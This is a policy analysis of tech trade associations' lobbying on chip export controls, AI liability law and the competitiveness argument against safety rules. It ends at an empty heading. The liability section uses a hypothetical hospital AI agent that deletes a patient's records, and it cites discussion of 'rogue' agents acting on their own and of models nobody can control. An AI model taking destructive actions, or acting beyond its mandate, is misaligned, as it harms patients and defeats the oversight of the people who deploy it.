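In 2026, supporters of tighter controls tried again to attach their measures to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so a measure attached to it has a much better chance of becoming law than a separate bill. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported that the Senate's version would include the Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act.

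| Measure | What it would do, as reported in December | Objections from ITI and its allies |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to stop licences for other advanced chips | 18 months is "an eternity" |
| Chip Security Act | Have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad | Buyers would think that American products "cannot be trusted" |
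| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of foreign chipmaking equipment, after giving allies 150 days to align their own controls | It would undermine American diplomacy |

The AI OVERWATCH Act revives part of the GAIN AI Act. American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports the bill, says it would allow sales of less advanced chips only if they did not harm American supply or help an adversary's military. The bill would also restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, using language that Senator McCormick backed.

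The MATCH Act covers the equipment that China needs to make its own chips. The version before a House committee in April would give officials 90 days to identify the equipment and factories that most need controls (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). If allies then failed to restrict their companies' sales, the United States would apply its own controls to those companies (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026). The Dutch government objected on behalf of ASML, which makes machines that print circuits on silicon. The associations' warning about diplomacy was therefore well founded, although the bill is designed to pressure allies.

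ITI and other industry groups asked Congress in a letter on 3 September to remove all three measures. Anthropic supported the measures and left ITI over the letter. *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (Curi, 2026) reports that the review period in the AI OVERWATCH Act had by then fallen from two years to 18 months. Negotiators later softened the MATCH Act as well, so that ASML would need permission to service restricted machines in China instead of facing an outright ban.

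The associations had few allies in Congress even before the autumn. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42–2 in January and the Chip Security Act by 42–0 in March. Conservative groups including Heritage Action also supported the measures. The White House was a more useful ally. Semafor reported in August that the White House opposed all three measures, although it had given senators technical help with the wording.

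### How the Nvidia affair changed the politics

On 29 October 2026, the New York Times reported that Jensen Huang was close to Alice Huang, whom American intelligence officials believed to be a Chinese asset. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips and already faced allegations of helping China get restricted ones. Megaspeed says verifiable evidence does not support the reports about its business. Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair, resigned on 12 November and returned as chief executive 11 days later, after President Trump lobbied Nvidia's board.

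Lau and colleagues write that the scandal drew attention to the government's own decisions. On 19 November Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licensing records showing that the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by 11 May. These included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now classes as Chinese military companies. The sellers had not delivered any of the chips by that date, and Nvidia said it had since stopped sending its H200 chips to China.

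The licensing records weaken ITI's 2025 argument that Congress should give BIS more resources before changing the law. More staff might have caught more smugglers, but the department had chosen to allow these sales. Only a different policy would have stopped them, and the AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress impose one. However, the records don't show that any of these chips helped China's military.

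The affair also appears to have changed Nvidia's position. Along with its tracking requirement, the company said on 30 November that Congress and the administration should decide which chips can go to countries of concern, and in what numbers. It said this a day before Huang was due to face questions in Congress, which gives some reason to doubt whether the change will last. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, the Republican senator Jim Banks accused Nvidia of spending $5 million lobbying against his bill the year before and asked, "and now you're saying you're for it?"

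Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, supported the three measures for the first time that day, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that his was the last approval congressional leaders needed to include them, with the final text expected within days. The scandal probably helped the measures, but it did not create their majority, since committees had voted on them months earlier. The Democrats' victory in November had also given Republicans a reason to settle the matter before they lost control of Congress.

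Next year, Foster plans to introduce a bill that would require an advanced chip to have a valid government licence to operate, and to prove that it has one before connecting to other chips. The bill would go further than the Chip Security Act, which would let the government know where chips are, because it could let the government decide who may use them, including inside the United States.

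## Who do they think should pay when AI causes harm?

Liability law determines who pays for harm, and a company that expects to pay has a reason to be careful. Trade associations generally want AI companies to pay only when they were at fault. They also want public officials, not injured people, to enforce new AI statutes.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to manage its files, and the agent deletes a patient's records just before an operation. The main legal concepts would apply as follows:

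- Negligence: the developer pays if it was careless, for example because it skipped a test that would have exposed the fault.
- Strict liability: the developer pays even if it took every reasonable precaution.
- Product liability: the developer pays if the agent was defective, for example because it could delete files without asking anyone to confirm. Some of these claims require proof of carelessness and others do not.
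- Safe harbour: the developer escapes some claims because it took certain steps in advance, such as passing an outside check.
- Developer and deployer: the developer built the agent, but it may blame the hospital, which deployed it, for giving it too much access.

A private right of action would let the patient sue under a statute without waiting for the attorney general to do so.

### What the associations told state legislators

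Many of the associations' recent letters on liability concern chatbots. The privacy group EPIC and two consumer groups wrote a model bill that treats chatbots as products. By July 2026, legislators had introduced it in seven states, including Illinois and Maryland, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2026), which helped write the bill.

New Jersey's version followed in October. It would require companies to ensure that their chatbots do not injure users, and companies could be liable even if they had taken all reasonable care, as Giella reported in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (2026). One Assembly committee has approved it, and a second was considering it in mid-November.

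NetChoice (2026) opposed the Illinois version because it considers AI systems too unlike ordinary products. A brake pad stays the same after it leaves the factory and fails in predictable ways, whereas a chatbot's answers depend on what users type, and their effects depend on how users interpret them. NetChoice said that liability regardless of how careful a developer was is "not liability in any traditional legal sense", although the same testimony accepts such strict liability for brake pads, drugs and electrical parts. At least one court has let a product liability claim against a chatbot developer proceed, in *Garcia v. Character.AI*, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*.

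NetChoice wanted Illinois to rely on its existing negligence and fraud laws. But later that month, NetChoice (2026) objected to another Illinois bill's clause preserving product liability claims. It seems to support existing law only where that law requires fault.

As in the fight over SB 1047, the associations do not want developers to be held liable for what other people do with their models. In a letter on Maryland's chatbot bill, CCIA (2026) asked legislators not to make developers or deployers pay for "the harmful actions of users", and said liability should fall on whoever is best placed to prevent the harm. These two principles can conflict. If someone carries out a bombing using a chatbot's instructions, that user is at fault, but the developer may have been best placed to prevent the attack by training the model to refuse.

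Rhode Island's H 8052 would make developers strictly liable for injuries their AI systems cause to people who weren't using them. TechNet (2026) called this "unprecedented" and warned that the developer of an open-source model could be liable for uses it knew nothing about. But TechNet also acknowledges that the developer would not be liable if the downstream user had been negligent or had deliberately caused harm, so the bill would seldom make a developer pay for a criminal's misuse. TechNet's complaint is more reasonable when someone carefully modifies an open model and an accident follows, because the developer could still have to pay.

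H 8052 is also less novel than TechNet suggested. It offers a defence if the AI system met the standard of care expected of a human doing the same job. Employers similarly must usually pay for harm their workers carelessly cause on the job, even if they trained and supervised those workers well. TechNet argued that a general-purpose model does too many jobs for any single human standard to apply.

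The bill would also let courts presume that an AI system had the intent needed for certain claims if a person acting the same way would have had it. The presumption is meant to close a gap in the law. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an AI agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law", as Stanciuc reported in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026). TechNet objected that AI systems have no intentions. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a safety group, avoids the question of machine intent in its model bill, which bars developers from arguing in their defense that the model acted on its own.

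TechNet told Maryland legislators that private rights of action "lead to frivolous lawsuits" and that only the attorney general should enforce the state's companion chatbot bill. CCIA (2026) warned New York about "costly, time-intensive claims based on subjective criteria". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce calls private suits "prone to abuse", but it is discussing privacy law, so the phrase does not establish its view on AI.

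A weak lawsuit can cost a company a lot of money even if the company wins. But an attorney general cannot take every case, and civil penalties often go to the state instead of the victim. Supporters of private suits have interests too. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, backs a federal bill that would allow such suits, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee.

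### Does liability chill innovation or pay for care?

The associations say that strict liability discourages innovation. Supporters of strict liability reply that it gives companies a financial reason to take precautions.

Suppose a developer can spend $5 million on a precaution that cuts the chance of a $1 billion disaster from 2% to 1%. Expected damages fall from $20 million to $10 million, so the precaution is well worth its cost to society. Whether the developer takes it depends on the liability rule and how much the developer could pay in damages. The table assumes courts always recognise when a developer has skipped the precaution.

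| Rule | Most the developer can pay | Expected payout without the precaution | Expected payout with it | Saving | Spends $5 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $1 billion | $20 million | $10 million | $10 million | Yes |
| Strict liability | $300 million | $6 million | $3 million | $3 million | No |
| Negligence | $1 billion | $20 million | $0 | $20 million | Yes |
| Negligence | $300 million | $6 million | $0 | $6 million | Yes |

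TechNet told Rhode Island that strict liability "removes the incentive for investment in safety measures". This is wrong for a developer that can pay in full for the harm it causes, because the precaution saves twice what it costs. Victoria Gu, a Rhode Island senator who sponsored similar legislation in 2025, rightly argued that such a developer would take more care (What's Up Newp, 2025).

TechNet's claim does hold for the developer that can pay only $300 million. Under strict liability, the $5 million precaution would save it only $3 million, so it skips the precaution. Under negligence, the precaution would save it the whole $6 million, so it takes it. With these numbers, a developer must be able to pay at least $500 million for strict liability to make the precaution worthwhile, but only $250 million for negligence to do so.

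That advantage disappears if courts often miss carelessness. The smaller developer would skip the precaution if it had more than a one-in-six chance of escaping blame. Victims also usually have to prove a more than 50% chance that the carelessness caused the harm. The precaution would have prevented only half of these disasters, so the chance that its absence caused any particular one is exactly 50%, and victims could lose every time.

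TechNet objected to H 8052 on similar grounds, arguing that it is very hard to trace an injury to "a specific development decision". But that difficulty is a bigger problem for negligence, the rule TechNet prefers, because negligence depends on finding a careless decision. Under H 8052, a victim would have to connect the injury only to what the AI system did.

The associations have a better argument about innovation. A developer that takes the precaution has a total cost of $5 million under negligence. Under strict liability, it also expects to pay $10 million in damages, which raises the total to $15 million. A product that would earn $12 million before these costs is therefore worth releasing under negligence but not under strict liability.

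If the $12 million were the product's only benefit, society would be better off without it. But if the product were also worth $8 million to its users beyond what they paid, its total benefit would be $20 million, and strict liability would have blocked a worthwhile product. This is most likely to happen with open-source models, because their developers collect little of the value other people get from them. In their letters, TechNet, NetChoice and CCIA do not estimate how many useful products would disappear, or how much harm would go uncompensated under the rules they prefer.

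Insurance could restore the incentive to be careful, because an insurer covering the full $1 billion would need to charge at least $20 million without the precaution and $10 million with it. But a developer that can pay only $300 million has little reason to buy that much cover unless the law requires it, and the discount works only if the insurer can check that the developer has taken the precaution. TechNet says the exposure under H 8052 would be difficult to "predict, mitigate, or insure against", which may be true of a new risk with few past claims. If insurers can't price the risk, however, the people it threatens probably can't either, and without liability they would bear the cost.

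Supporters of liability say less about harms that no company could pay for. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would hold frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, without requiring victims to prove a defect. Frontier developers can pay far more than a start-up can, but a pandemic could cost more than even the largest of them is worth. Like the developer with $300 million, that company would be unable to pay for all the harm, which is a strong reason to require testing and audits as well.

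### The federal bills

The AI LEAD Act, introduced in September 2025 by Senators Dick Durbin (D-IL) and Josh Hawley (R-MO), conflicts with most of what the associations want. The bill would let an injured person sue a developer in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous. The last ground is strict liability, and it covers misuse that the developer could reasonably have foreseen. Groups of victims, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could also sue, and states could pass stronger protections.

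The bill gives developers some protection. Someone who claims that a design was careless must usually show that a reasonable alternative would have been safer. A developer is also not strictly liable for harm caused solely by another company's "substantial modification", but a change counts as one only if the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it. Open-source licences normally permit modification, so this exception would give little protection to the developers TechNet was worried about.

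The AI LEAD Act would also divide the associations' members. A bank or retailer that used someone else's AI system could usually be dismissed from a lawsuit if the developer was in court and able to pay. If the developer was insolvent, the bank or retailer might have to pay instead. This would help victims of the $300 million developer, but it would also give customers a reason to avoid small AI suppliers.

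Companies that sell software to other businesses, such as BSA's members, would be concerned that the bill would ban unreasonable limits on liability, because they often use contracts to limit what they owe customers when something fails. The bill also defines AI as software that makes or assists predictions or decisions by almost any computational method, which would cover much ordinary business software. Companies with popular consumer chatbots probably have more to fear from group lawsuits and claims for emotional distress, which the bill allows.

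Rhode Island is an example of these divided interests. PRA Group, a debt-collection company, praised legislators for holding AI developers accountable but opposed H 8052 because it might cover companies that legislators did not mean to target (PRA Group's *Memorandum in Opposition to Rhode Island HB 8052* (2026)). The bill counted anyone who fine-tuned a model as a developer. That may also explain why the Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026), which represents 6,280 businesses in 50 industries, opposed it.

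Marsha Blackburn's draft TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, released in March 2026, combines similar liability with preemption of state laws, which the associations want. It would override state laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models, according to National Law Review's *The Politics of AI Regulation* (2026). Frontier developers would no longer have to comply with California's SB 53, for example. The draft would also let private parties and public officials sue developers over defective designs, missing warnings, broken promises and unreasonably dangerous products. Barnes & Thornburg, a law firm, confirms that the claims include strict liability.

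The Trump administration also favors liability as an alternative to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best way to guarantee safety was to make creators "liable for what they build and generate", Stanciuc reported. This supports the associations' preference for existing law but not their wish to shield developers from responsibility for misuse. Existing law may also be too uncertain for this approach to work. Eastland (2026) writes in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that there are few precedents on who pays when an agent acts on its own, or on how careful its developer must be.

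Two proposals from the autumn would settle some of this. Hawley wants developers to pay for reckless design and users to pay for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). His bill with Democrat Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make developers pay for harm their agents cause even if they had taken reasonable care. It is meant to make suing easier for third parties, as Wu reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). The Hawley-Murphy bill is much closer to the fault-based rule the associations prefer.

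### Protection in return for safety steps

TechNet asked Rhode Island to give developers a defence if they followed "recognized safety frameworks". Several states have considered such safe harbours. How strong an incentive they create depends on what a developer must do to qualify.

Illinois's SB 3444, which OpenAI backed, would shield a frontier developer from liability for critical harms if the developer had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, according to PPC Land. A developer that published both documents but carelessly skipped the $5 million precaution would owe nothing unless a court found it reckless. Experts told Fortune (2026) in April that the bill was unlikely to pass.

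The original version of California's SB 813 required more of companies seeking protection from liability. It offered them some protection in return for voluntary certification by an independent body, which would check whether they met a heightened standard of care, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). Ohio's HB 628 would give verified developers a presumption in their favour that a victim could try to rebut, according to a Citizen Portal hearing summary. This protection is weaker than the one in Illinois because a victim with good evidence could still win.

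California's legislature passed a later version of SB 813 in August 2026. The bill requires a state agency to take steps by 2028 to select and regulate the evaluators, according to CalMatters. Even without a formal liability shield, a developer could show a court an evaluator's approval as evidence that it had taken reasonable care.

### Europe's two directives

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It kept liability based on fault but would have made fault easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and could sometimes have presumed that a company's breach of its duties caused the harm. These powers would have helped with the difficulty of proving causation, which makes negligence so weak in the example above.

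Technology associations in Brussels questioned the need for the proposed AI Liability Directive, since the EU had just updated its Product Liability Directive. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Axel Voss, who led the European Parliament's work on it, complained that the withdrawal benefited big technology companies. The associations' opposition does not prove that they caused the withdrawal.

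The updated Product Liability Directive goes further than the withdrawn proposal in one respect, by making companies liable for defective software, including AI, without proof of fault. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and exempts open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. CCIA warned Maryland that strict liability might make companies stop offering chatbots there. That warning will look less convincing if companies keep offering them in Europe. However, European victims must still show that a product was defective, while New Jersey's bill would make companies responsible for preventing injury altogether.

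## Does the competitiveness argument hold?

The associations have made the same argument against both state safety bills and chip controls, that such rules would slow American companies and give an advantage to their rivals, usually Chinese ones. This competitiveness argument has four steps.

1. The rule raises developers' costs.
2. The costs slow frontier developers down.
3. Rivals that don't have to follow the rule gain as a result.
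4. Their gain does more harm than the risk that the rule would have reduced.

The associations write at length about the first step, detailing deadlines, paperwork and penalties, but usually assert the next two in a sentence. The Consumer Technology Association told Newsom that SB 53 and four other bills put "global AI leadership in jeopardy". Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce writes that state laws will "undermine the nation's innovation and leadership in the technology sector", and cites a projection that Colorado's AI Act would cost the state 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output. But that law dealt with discrimination, so job losses in Colorado would not show that a frontier developer had fallen behind a Chinese one.

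The associations do argue for the third step when they discuss chips. They say Chinese chipmakers would gain because foreign buyers would switch suppliers. But they seldom explain how requiring companies to report incidents to California would help Chinese laboratories.

Trade associations usually leave out the fourth step, which is to weigh the competitive loss against the harm a rule would prevent. NetChoice and its co-signers came closest in the fight over SB 1047, when they called the harms the bill was meant to prevent "entirely theoretical". If a rule prevents no harm, no loss to a rival is justified. Anyone who thinks the risk is real still has to make the comparison.

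### What does compliance cost?

A $2 million outside audit would cost 0.4% of yearly revenue for a developer that earns $500 million, but 40% for a start-up that earns $5 million. The start-up would have a strong complaint if it had to pay, but a revenue threshold like the one in Illinois would exempt it. It would also struggle to train a covered model, because a training run at SB 53's threshold costs in the high tens of millions of dollars, according to expert estimates in *SB 53 FAQs*. A well-funded start-up with few customers could afford that and still be exempt from the audit, but that is a gap in the law rather than a burden on small companies.

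Published cost figures for the real laws are mostly estimates. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 covers costs to the state, such as enforcing the whistleblower rules, so it is little help in judging the competitiveness argument.

One of the few estimates of what compliance would cost developers comes from a critic of New York's RAISE Act. The American Enterprise Institute's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* reports that leading language models, asked to read the bill, estimated that compliance would take 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, or roughly one full-time employee. At $250 an hour, that would cost about $270,000 to $700,000, which is at most 0.14% of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million. A language model's guess is weak evidence, and the estimate of paperwork hours leaves out any losses from being barred from releasing a model,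 which the bill could have done before legislators amended it. Still, the author thinks supporters of such bills play down their costs, so the estimate is unlikely to be low on purpose.

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated that complying with a draft of the AI Act would cost 0.22% to 1.34% of the investment in a large model. The percentage is lowest for the biggest models because investment varies more than sevenfold across the three model sizes, while the compliance cost implied by these percentages varies by only about a quarter. The Future Society, a non-profit, wanted the Act to cover these models, and its analysis predates the final rules.

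Much of the spending would also happen without a law. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* compared a draft of the EU's code for general-purpose AI with public documents from more than a dozen companies. It found precedents for many of the code's safety measures, although a precedent at one company doesn't mean that the others do the same. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, similarly said that his bill only "put those commitments into law" (TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*). The EU code's safety chapter applies only to the "small number of providers of the most advanced models", according to the European Commission.

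If that is right, the associations should count only the extra burden of making these measures compulsory, such as legal fees, penalties and less freedom to change course. Even the full cost of the measures looks small compared with the cost of training. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) estimates that training programmes for this year's frontier models cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and projects that single training runs will pass $1 billion by 2027. A $2 million audit would add less than 1% to the cost of a $300 million programme.

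### Would the costs help China?

Delay usually matters more than expense to a frontier developer. A rule that is cheap to comply with can still do damage if a company has to wait for permission before it releases a model. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, writes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that a compulsory security assessment in China held up Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot for about six months.

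The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois don't require permission to release a model, and a company can keep training and selling during a yearly audit. The laws may still cause some delay, because few people can test a frontier model and a company cannot always hire more. But the second step of the argument was much stronger against SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act, which would have banned the release of some models.

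The third step depends on how rivals are regulated. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, told a House subcommittee that America's adversaries "bend their laws" in pursuit of AI. China has done so to some extent. When it issued rules for generative AI in 2023, it dropped a plan to license every service in advance. But it kept compulsory security assessments, algorithm filings and a duty to uphold "core socialist values". Chinese developers therefore still face considerable regulation, though their duties differ from those in American safety laws.

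The harm from a delay also depends on the size of America's lead. Abiri cites Stanford's AI Index, in which the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on a popular ranking fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. In late 2026 the best Chinese open models were still some months behind the American leaders. If the lead is six months, a rule that delays American developers once by two weeks would use up about a twelfth of it, while a wait like Baidu's would use up all of it. Abiri also quotes an estimate that the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China, so reporting duties are unlikely to decide which country is ahead.

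The fourth step requires weighing these losses against the danger. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic at $1 billion in damage. A $2 million audit would pay for itself if it cut the chance of a disaster that size by 0.2 percentage points. The audit would have to cut the chance by more if it also caused the US to lose ground to China, but an association that relies on this loss should at least estimate its size.

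### CCIA's $600 billion estimate

The most ambitious attempt to put a price on state AI laws is CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), by Trevor Wagener. It estimates that preempting those laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. The paper also says preemption will help "beat China in the AI race", but the calculation concerns the federal budget.

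The smaller part of the estimate, $39 billion, comes from cheaper government contracts. The government spends about $126 billion a year on professional services such as consulting and accounting, or $1.3 trillion over a decade. CCIA's research found that workers who use AI are 15% more productive on average. Wagener assumes that preemption would increase adoption by 20%. Multiplying the two gives a 3% productivity gain, and 3% of $1.3 trillion is $39 billion. This calculation holds only if an extra fifth of all workers start using AI. If half already do, a 20% increase in users would add only a tenth of all workers and produce half the saving.

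The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. CCIA starts from *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), a Penn Wharton Budget Model study that projects AI will make the American economy 1.5% larger by 2035. CCIA phases in that gain over the decade, reaching $659 billion in 2035. It then assumes that the government collects 17.3% of the extra output, the historical ratio of federal revenue to GDP. That gives $114 billion in 2035 and $561 billion over the whole period.

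CCIA misapplies the 1.5% figure. Arnon compared an economy with AI to one without it, but CCIA treats the figure as the difference between having preemption and not having it. Its calculation therefore assumes that AI will add nothing to the economy before 2036 unless Congress overrides state laws.

In the text itself, Wagener makes the less extreme prediction that state laws would push "most of the domestic benefits" of AI beyond the decade. Even that is hard to reconcile with Arnon's projection, which is based on how quickly people adopted earlier technologies such as personal computers and does not depend on preemption. The assumption also conflicts with the other half of CCIA's estimate, in which preemption increases adoption by only 20%. The table shows how the total changes with the inputs.

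| Change to CCIA's inputs | Extra tax revenue | Cheaper contracts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $561 billion | $39 billion | $600 billion |
| Government collects 15% of the extra output instead of 17.3% | $486 billion | $39 billion | $525 billion |
| Preemption adds 20% to AI's economic gain, instead of causing all of it | $112 billion | $39 billion | $151 billion |
| Preemption adds 5% to that gain and 5% to adoption by contractors | $28 billion | $10 billion | $38 billion |

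Using 20% in both halves removes three-quarters of the total. There is no good evidence for 20% either, and the true figure for frontier safety laws is probably much lower because those laws don't regulate the ordinary businesses that adopt AI.

Arnon also gives a "very preliminary" estimate that AI as a whole could reduce federal deficits by $400 billion from 2026 to 2035. CCIA credits preemption alone with more than that. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because AI can affect government spending as well as revenue, but Arnon's estimate still suggests that CCIA's is far too high.

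The fixed tax share is a smaller problem. AI may shift income from wages to profits, which the United States generally taxes less. A team at Yale found that federal revenue in 2030 would be little changed if AI increases growth slowly and $216 billion higher if growth is rapid, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026). CCIA's figure for that year is $47 billion.

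Six months earlier, Wagener had estimated much lower savings of up to $269 billion in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025). The later version used a lower productivity gain, which cut the savings on contracts from $65 billion to $39 billion. But it let the economic gains accumulate instead of adding the same $120 billion each year, which raised the estimated tax revenue from $204 billion to $561 billion. Letting the gains accumulate was reasonable, but both versions credit preemption with all of AI's contribution to growth.

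CCIA calls its November estimate conservative because it used the lowest of four forecasts of AI's economic effect. Using a low forecast for AI does not make the estimate of preemption's effect conservative.

### Can the argument tell good rules from bad ones?

Every safety rule costs something to comply with, so a trade association that considers only costs has a reason to oppose all of them. A rule requiring developers to protect their model weights from theft, for example, would be expensive, perhaps more so than an audit, and would apply only to American companies if China had no equivalent. But it would also stop Chinese companies from getting a frontier model for free. An association concerned about competitiveness should therefore support this rule, but one that considered only the costs would oppose it.

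A more careful version of the competitiveness argument would be based on how long a rule delays a release, whether it covers companies that can't afford to comply, and how much danger it removes. By these tests, a ban on releasing certain models or any duty that falls on small developers needs a strong justification, while a yearly audit of the largest companies needs much less. The associations' objections to specific problems in a bill, such as vague definitions and short deadlines, are often more useful to legislators than their warnings about China, because legislators can fix those problems.

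*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) uses a mathematical model in which one company builds a general AI system and another adapts it for a particular use. In the model, a weak safety standard that applies only to the second company can make the product less safe. Suitable standards for both can make it safer and better performing than it would be without regulation, because each company can rely on the other to do its part. This is a theoretical result, and nobody has shown that real developers behave this way. But it gives some reason to doubt BSA's and the U.S. Chamber's preference for regulating uses, if that means not regulating the original developer.

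### Chips and Europe

The associations' domestic and trade positions seem to conflict. They warn that safety rules would let China catch up, but they have also opposed limits on selling China the chips it needs to do so.

The industry replies that both positions follow from wanting the world to build on American technology. Foreign sales pay for research, and a customer whose software and staff depend on American products is less likely to switch to Chinese ones. On this view, a safety rule that delays a model's release and an export control that blocks a chip sale both give a Chinese competitor an opportunity.

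This reply works fairly well for sales to countries such as Malaysia, but less well for China, where a laboratory can use American chips to train a model that competes with American ones. Abiri also cites a CSIS study of 30 semiconductor companies that found no evidence that export controls had harmed innovation at the companies they affected. If that holds for American exporters, lost sales have not yet reduced their research. The reply also doesn't show that safety duties put customers off. A foreign bank or government might prefer a model that an independent auditor has checked.

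In Europe, the feared competitor is often the United States. Tech Nation, a British network for technology founders, told a parliamentary committee about an "exodus of capital and companies to the US". In its survey, 43% of founders were considering moving their headquarters out of Britain. But according to Abiri's summary of the evidence, Tech Nation specifically cited shortages of talent and of money for growing companies.

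The legal scholar Anu Bradford, whom Abiri also cites, reaches a similar conclusion about the EU. Bradford accepts that digital regulation imposes real costs, especially on smaller companies, but attributes Europe's technology gap mainly to fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets. Europe is the best available test of whether strict rules make a region fall behind in technology, and Bradford's explanation gives the associations' argument only limited support.

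European governments have nevertheless taken the warning seriously. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes a growing "regulatory chill" in the EU. If the US loosens its rules to compete with China, and the EU loosens its own to compete with the US, both may end up with weaker safeguards and no advantage over each other.

### "Mutually Assured Deregulation"

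Abiri's article takes its title from this problem. Suppose, for example, that two countries each have a safety rule. If one drops its rule while the other keeps its own, the first gains 3 points of advantage and the second loses 3. Each dropped rule also creates a danger that takes 2 points from each country.

| | Country B keeps its rule | Country B drops its rule |
|---|---|---|
| Country A keeps its rule | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −5, B: +1 |
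| Country A drops its rule | A: +1, B: −5 | A: −4, B: −4 |

Country A gets a better result by dropping its rule whatever country B does, and the same is true for B. So both drop their rules and end up at −4, although they could have kept them and stayed at 0. But if dropping the rule gained a country only 1 point, each would do better to keep its rule whatever the other did. Competition therefore leads both countries to drop their rules and end up worse off only when the rules slow them down a lot, and the evidence on audits and incident reports does not suggest that those requirements do.

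Abiri mainly disputes the belief that every extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk. Abiri argues that this belief rests on three assumptions: that a lead will last, that safety rules cause serious delay, and that getting ahead without safeguards makes a country safer.

The best reply to the first is that delay matters more when the lead is short, since losing two months does more harm to a country three months ahead than to one three years ahead. Abiri's figures on the shrinking gap also end in February 2025, and some of the convergence may reflect tests that had become too easy to show differences between the best models. Supporters of safety rules face a further problem, because an American rule can do only so much about dangerous capabilities if Chinese developers will match any American model within months.

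For the second assumption, Abiri relies heavily on evidence from other industries. The median time American regulators took to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress funded the reviews and set deadlines. In Britain, companies that completed a scheme for testing financial products under supervision received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, though the scheme may simply have attracted better companies. Abiri also presents a survey as early evidence about AI rules, but it concerns investors in "digital assets", which usually means cryptocurrency. And Abiri concedes that the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest. These examples show that regulation need not slow an industry down, but a particular AI law still might.

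Defenders of the third assumption say that a country with the most powerful technology can deter its enemies. This may be true if the developer controls the model, but it is much less true if a rival has stolen the model or nobody can control it. Frontier safety rules address those last two cases.

The associations could also fairly object that few of them hold the extreme view Abiri attacks. BSA supports impact assessments, and TechNet wants a federal framework for evaluating national security risks. A critic has to answer their objections to particular rules as well as the general belief in speed.

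### Safety as an argument against regulation

Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies resist legislation by using safety work to steer legislators towards voluntary standards. Companies present their tests as rigorous science when defending their own safety frameworks, but describe the same science as too "nascent" to support binding rules when legislators propose them. Both claims lead to voluntary commitments and more research, some of which companies fund.

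The associations' position is clearest on open-source AI. Yew and Judge note that the AI Alliance asked for "discrete open-source exceptions throughout the bill" when it lobbied on SB 1047. Google had made a similar request about the EU's AI Act, and the final Act exempted many open-source systems, though not those in high-risk uses.

An argument can serve a company's interests and still be right. Yew and Judge do not claim that evaluations or open models fail to make AI safer. The tests SB 1047 relied on were immature, as Lofgren and Eshoo also thought, and a law that fixed them in place might have required the wrong ones. But immature science is a stronger argument against prescribing particular tests than against requiring companies to disclose the tests they run. That argument is also hard to reconcile with the claim that compliance is too expensive. A company that already tests its models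 voluntarily cannot count the whole cost of testing as a cost of complying with a law.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) sets a line about "U.S. competitiveness" from Lofgren's letter on SB 1047 beside statements against acting on tobacco in 1965 and on climate change in 1990, and invites readers to guess which is which. The resemblance doesn't show that Lofgren was wrong, and she is a legislator rather than a lobbyist. The paper's stronger argument is that regulators often need documentation and disclosure rules to get the evidence critics demand, so waiting for the evidence first can mean never getting it.

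### Supporters of safety rules use the argument too

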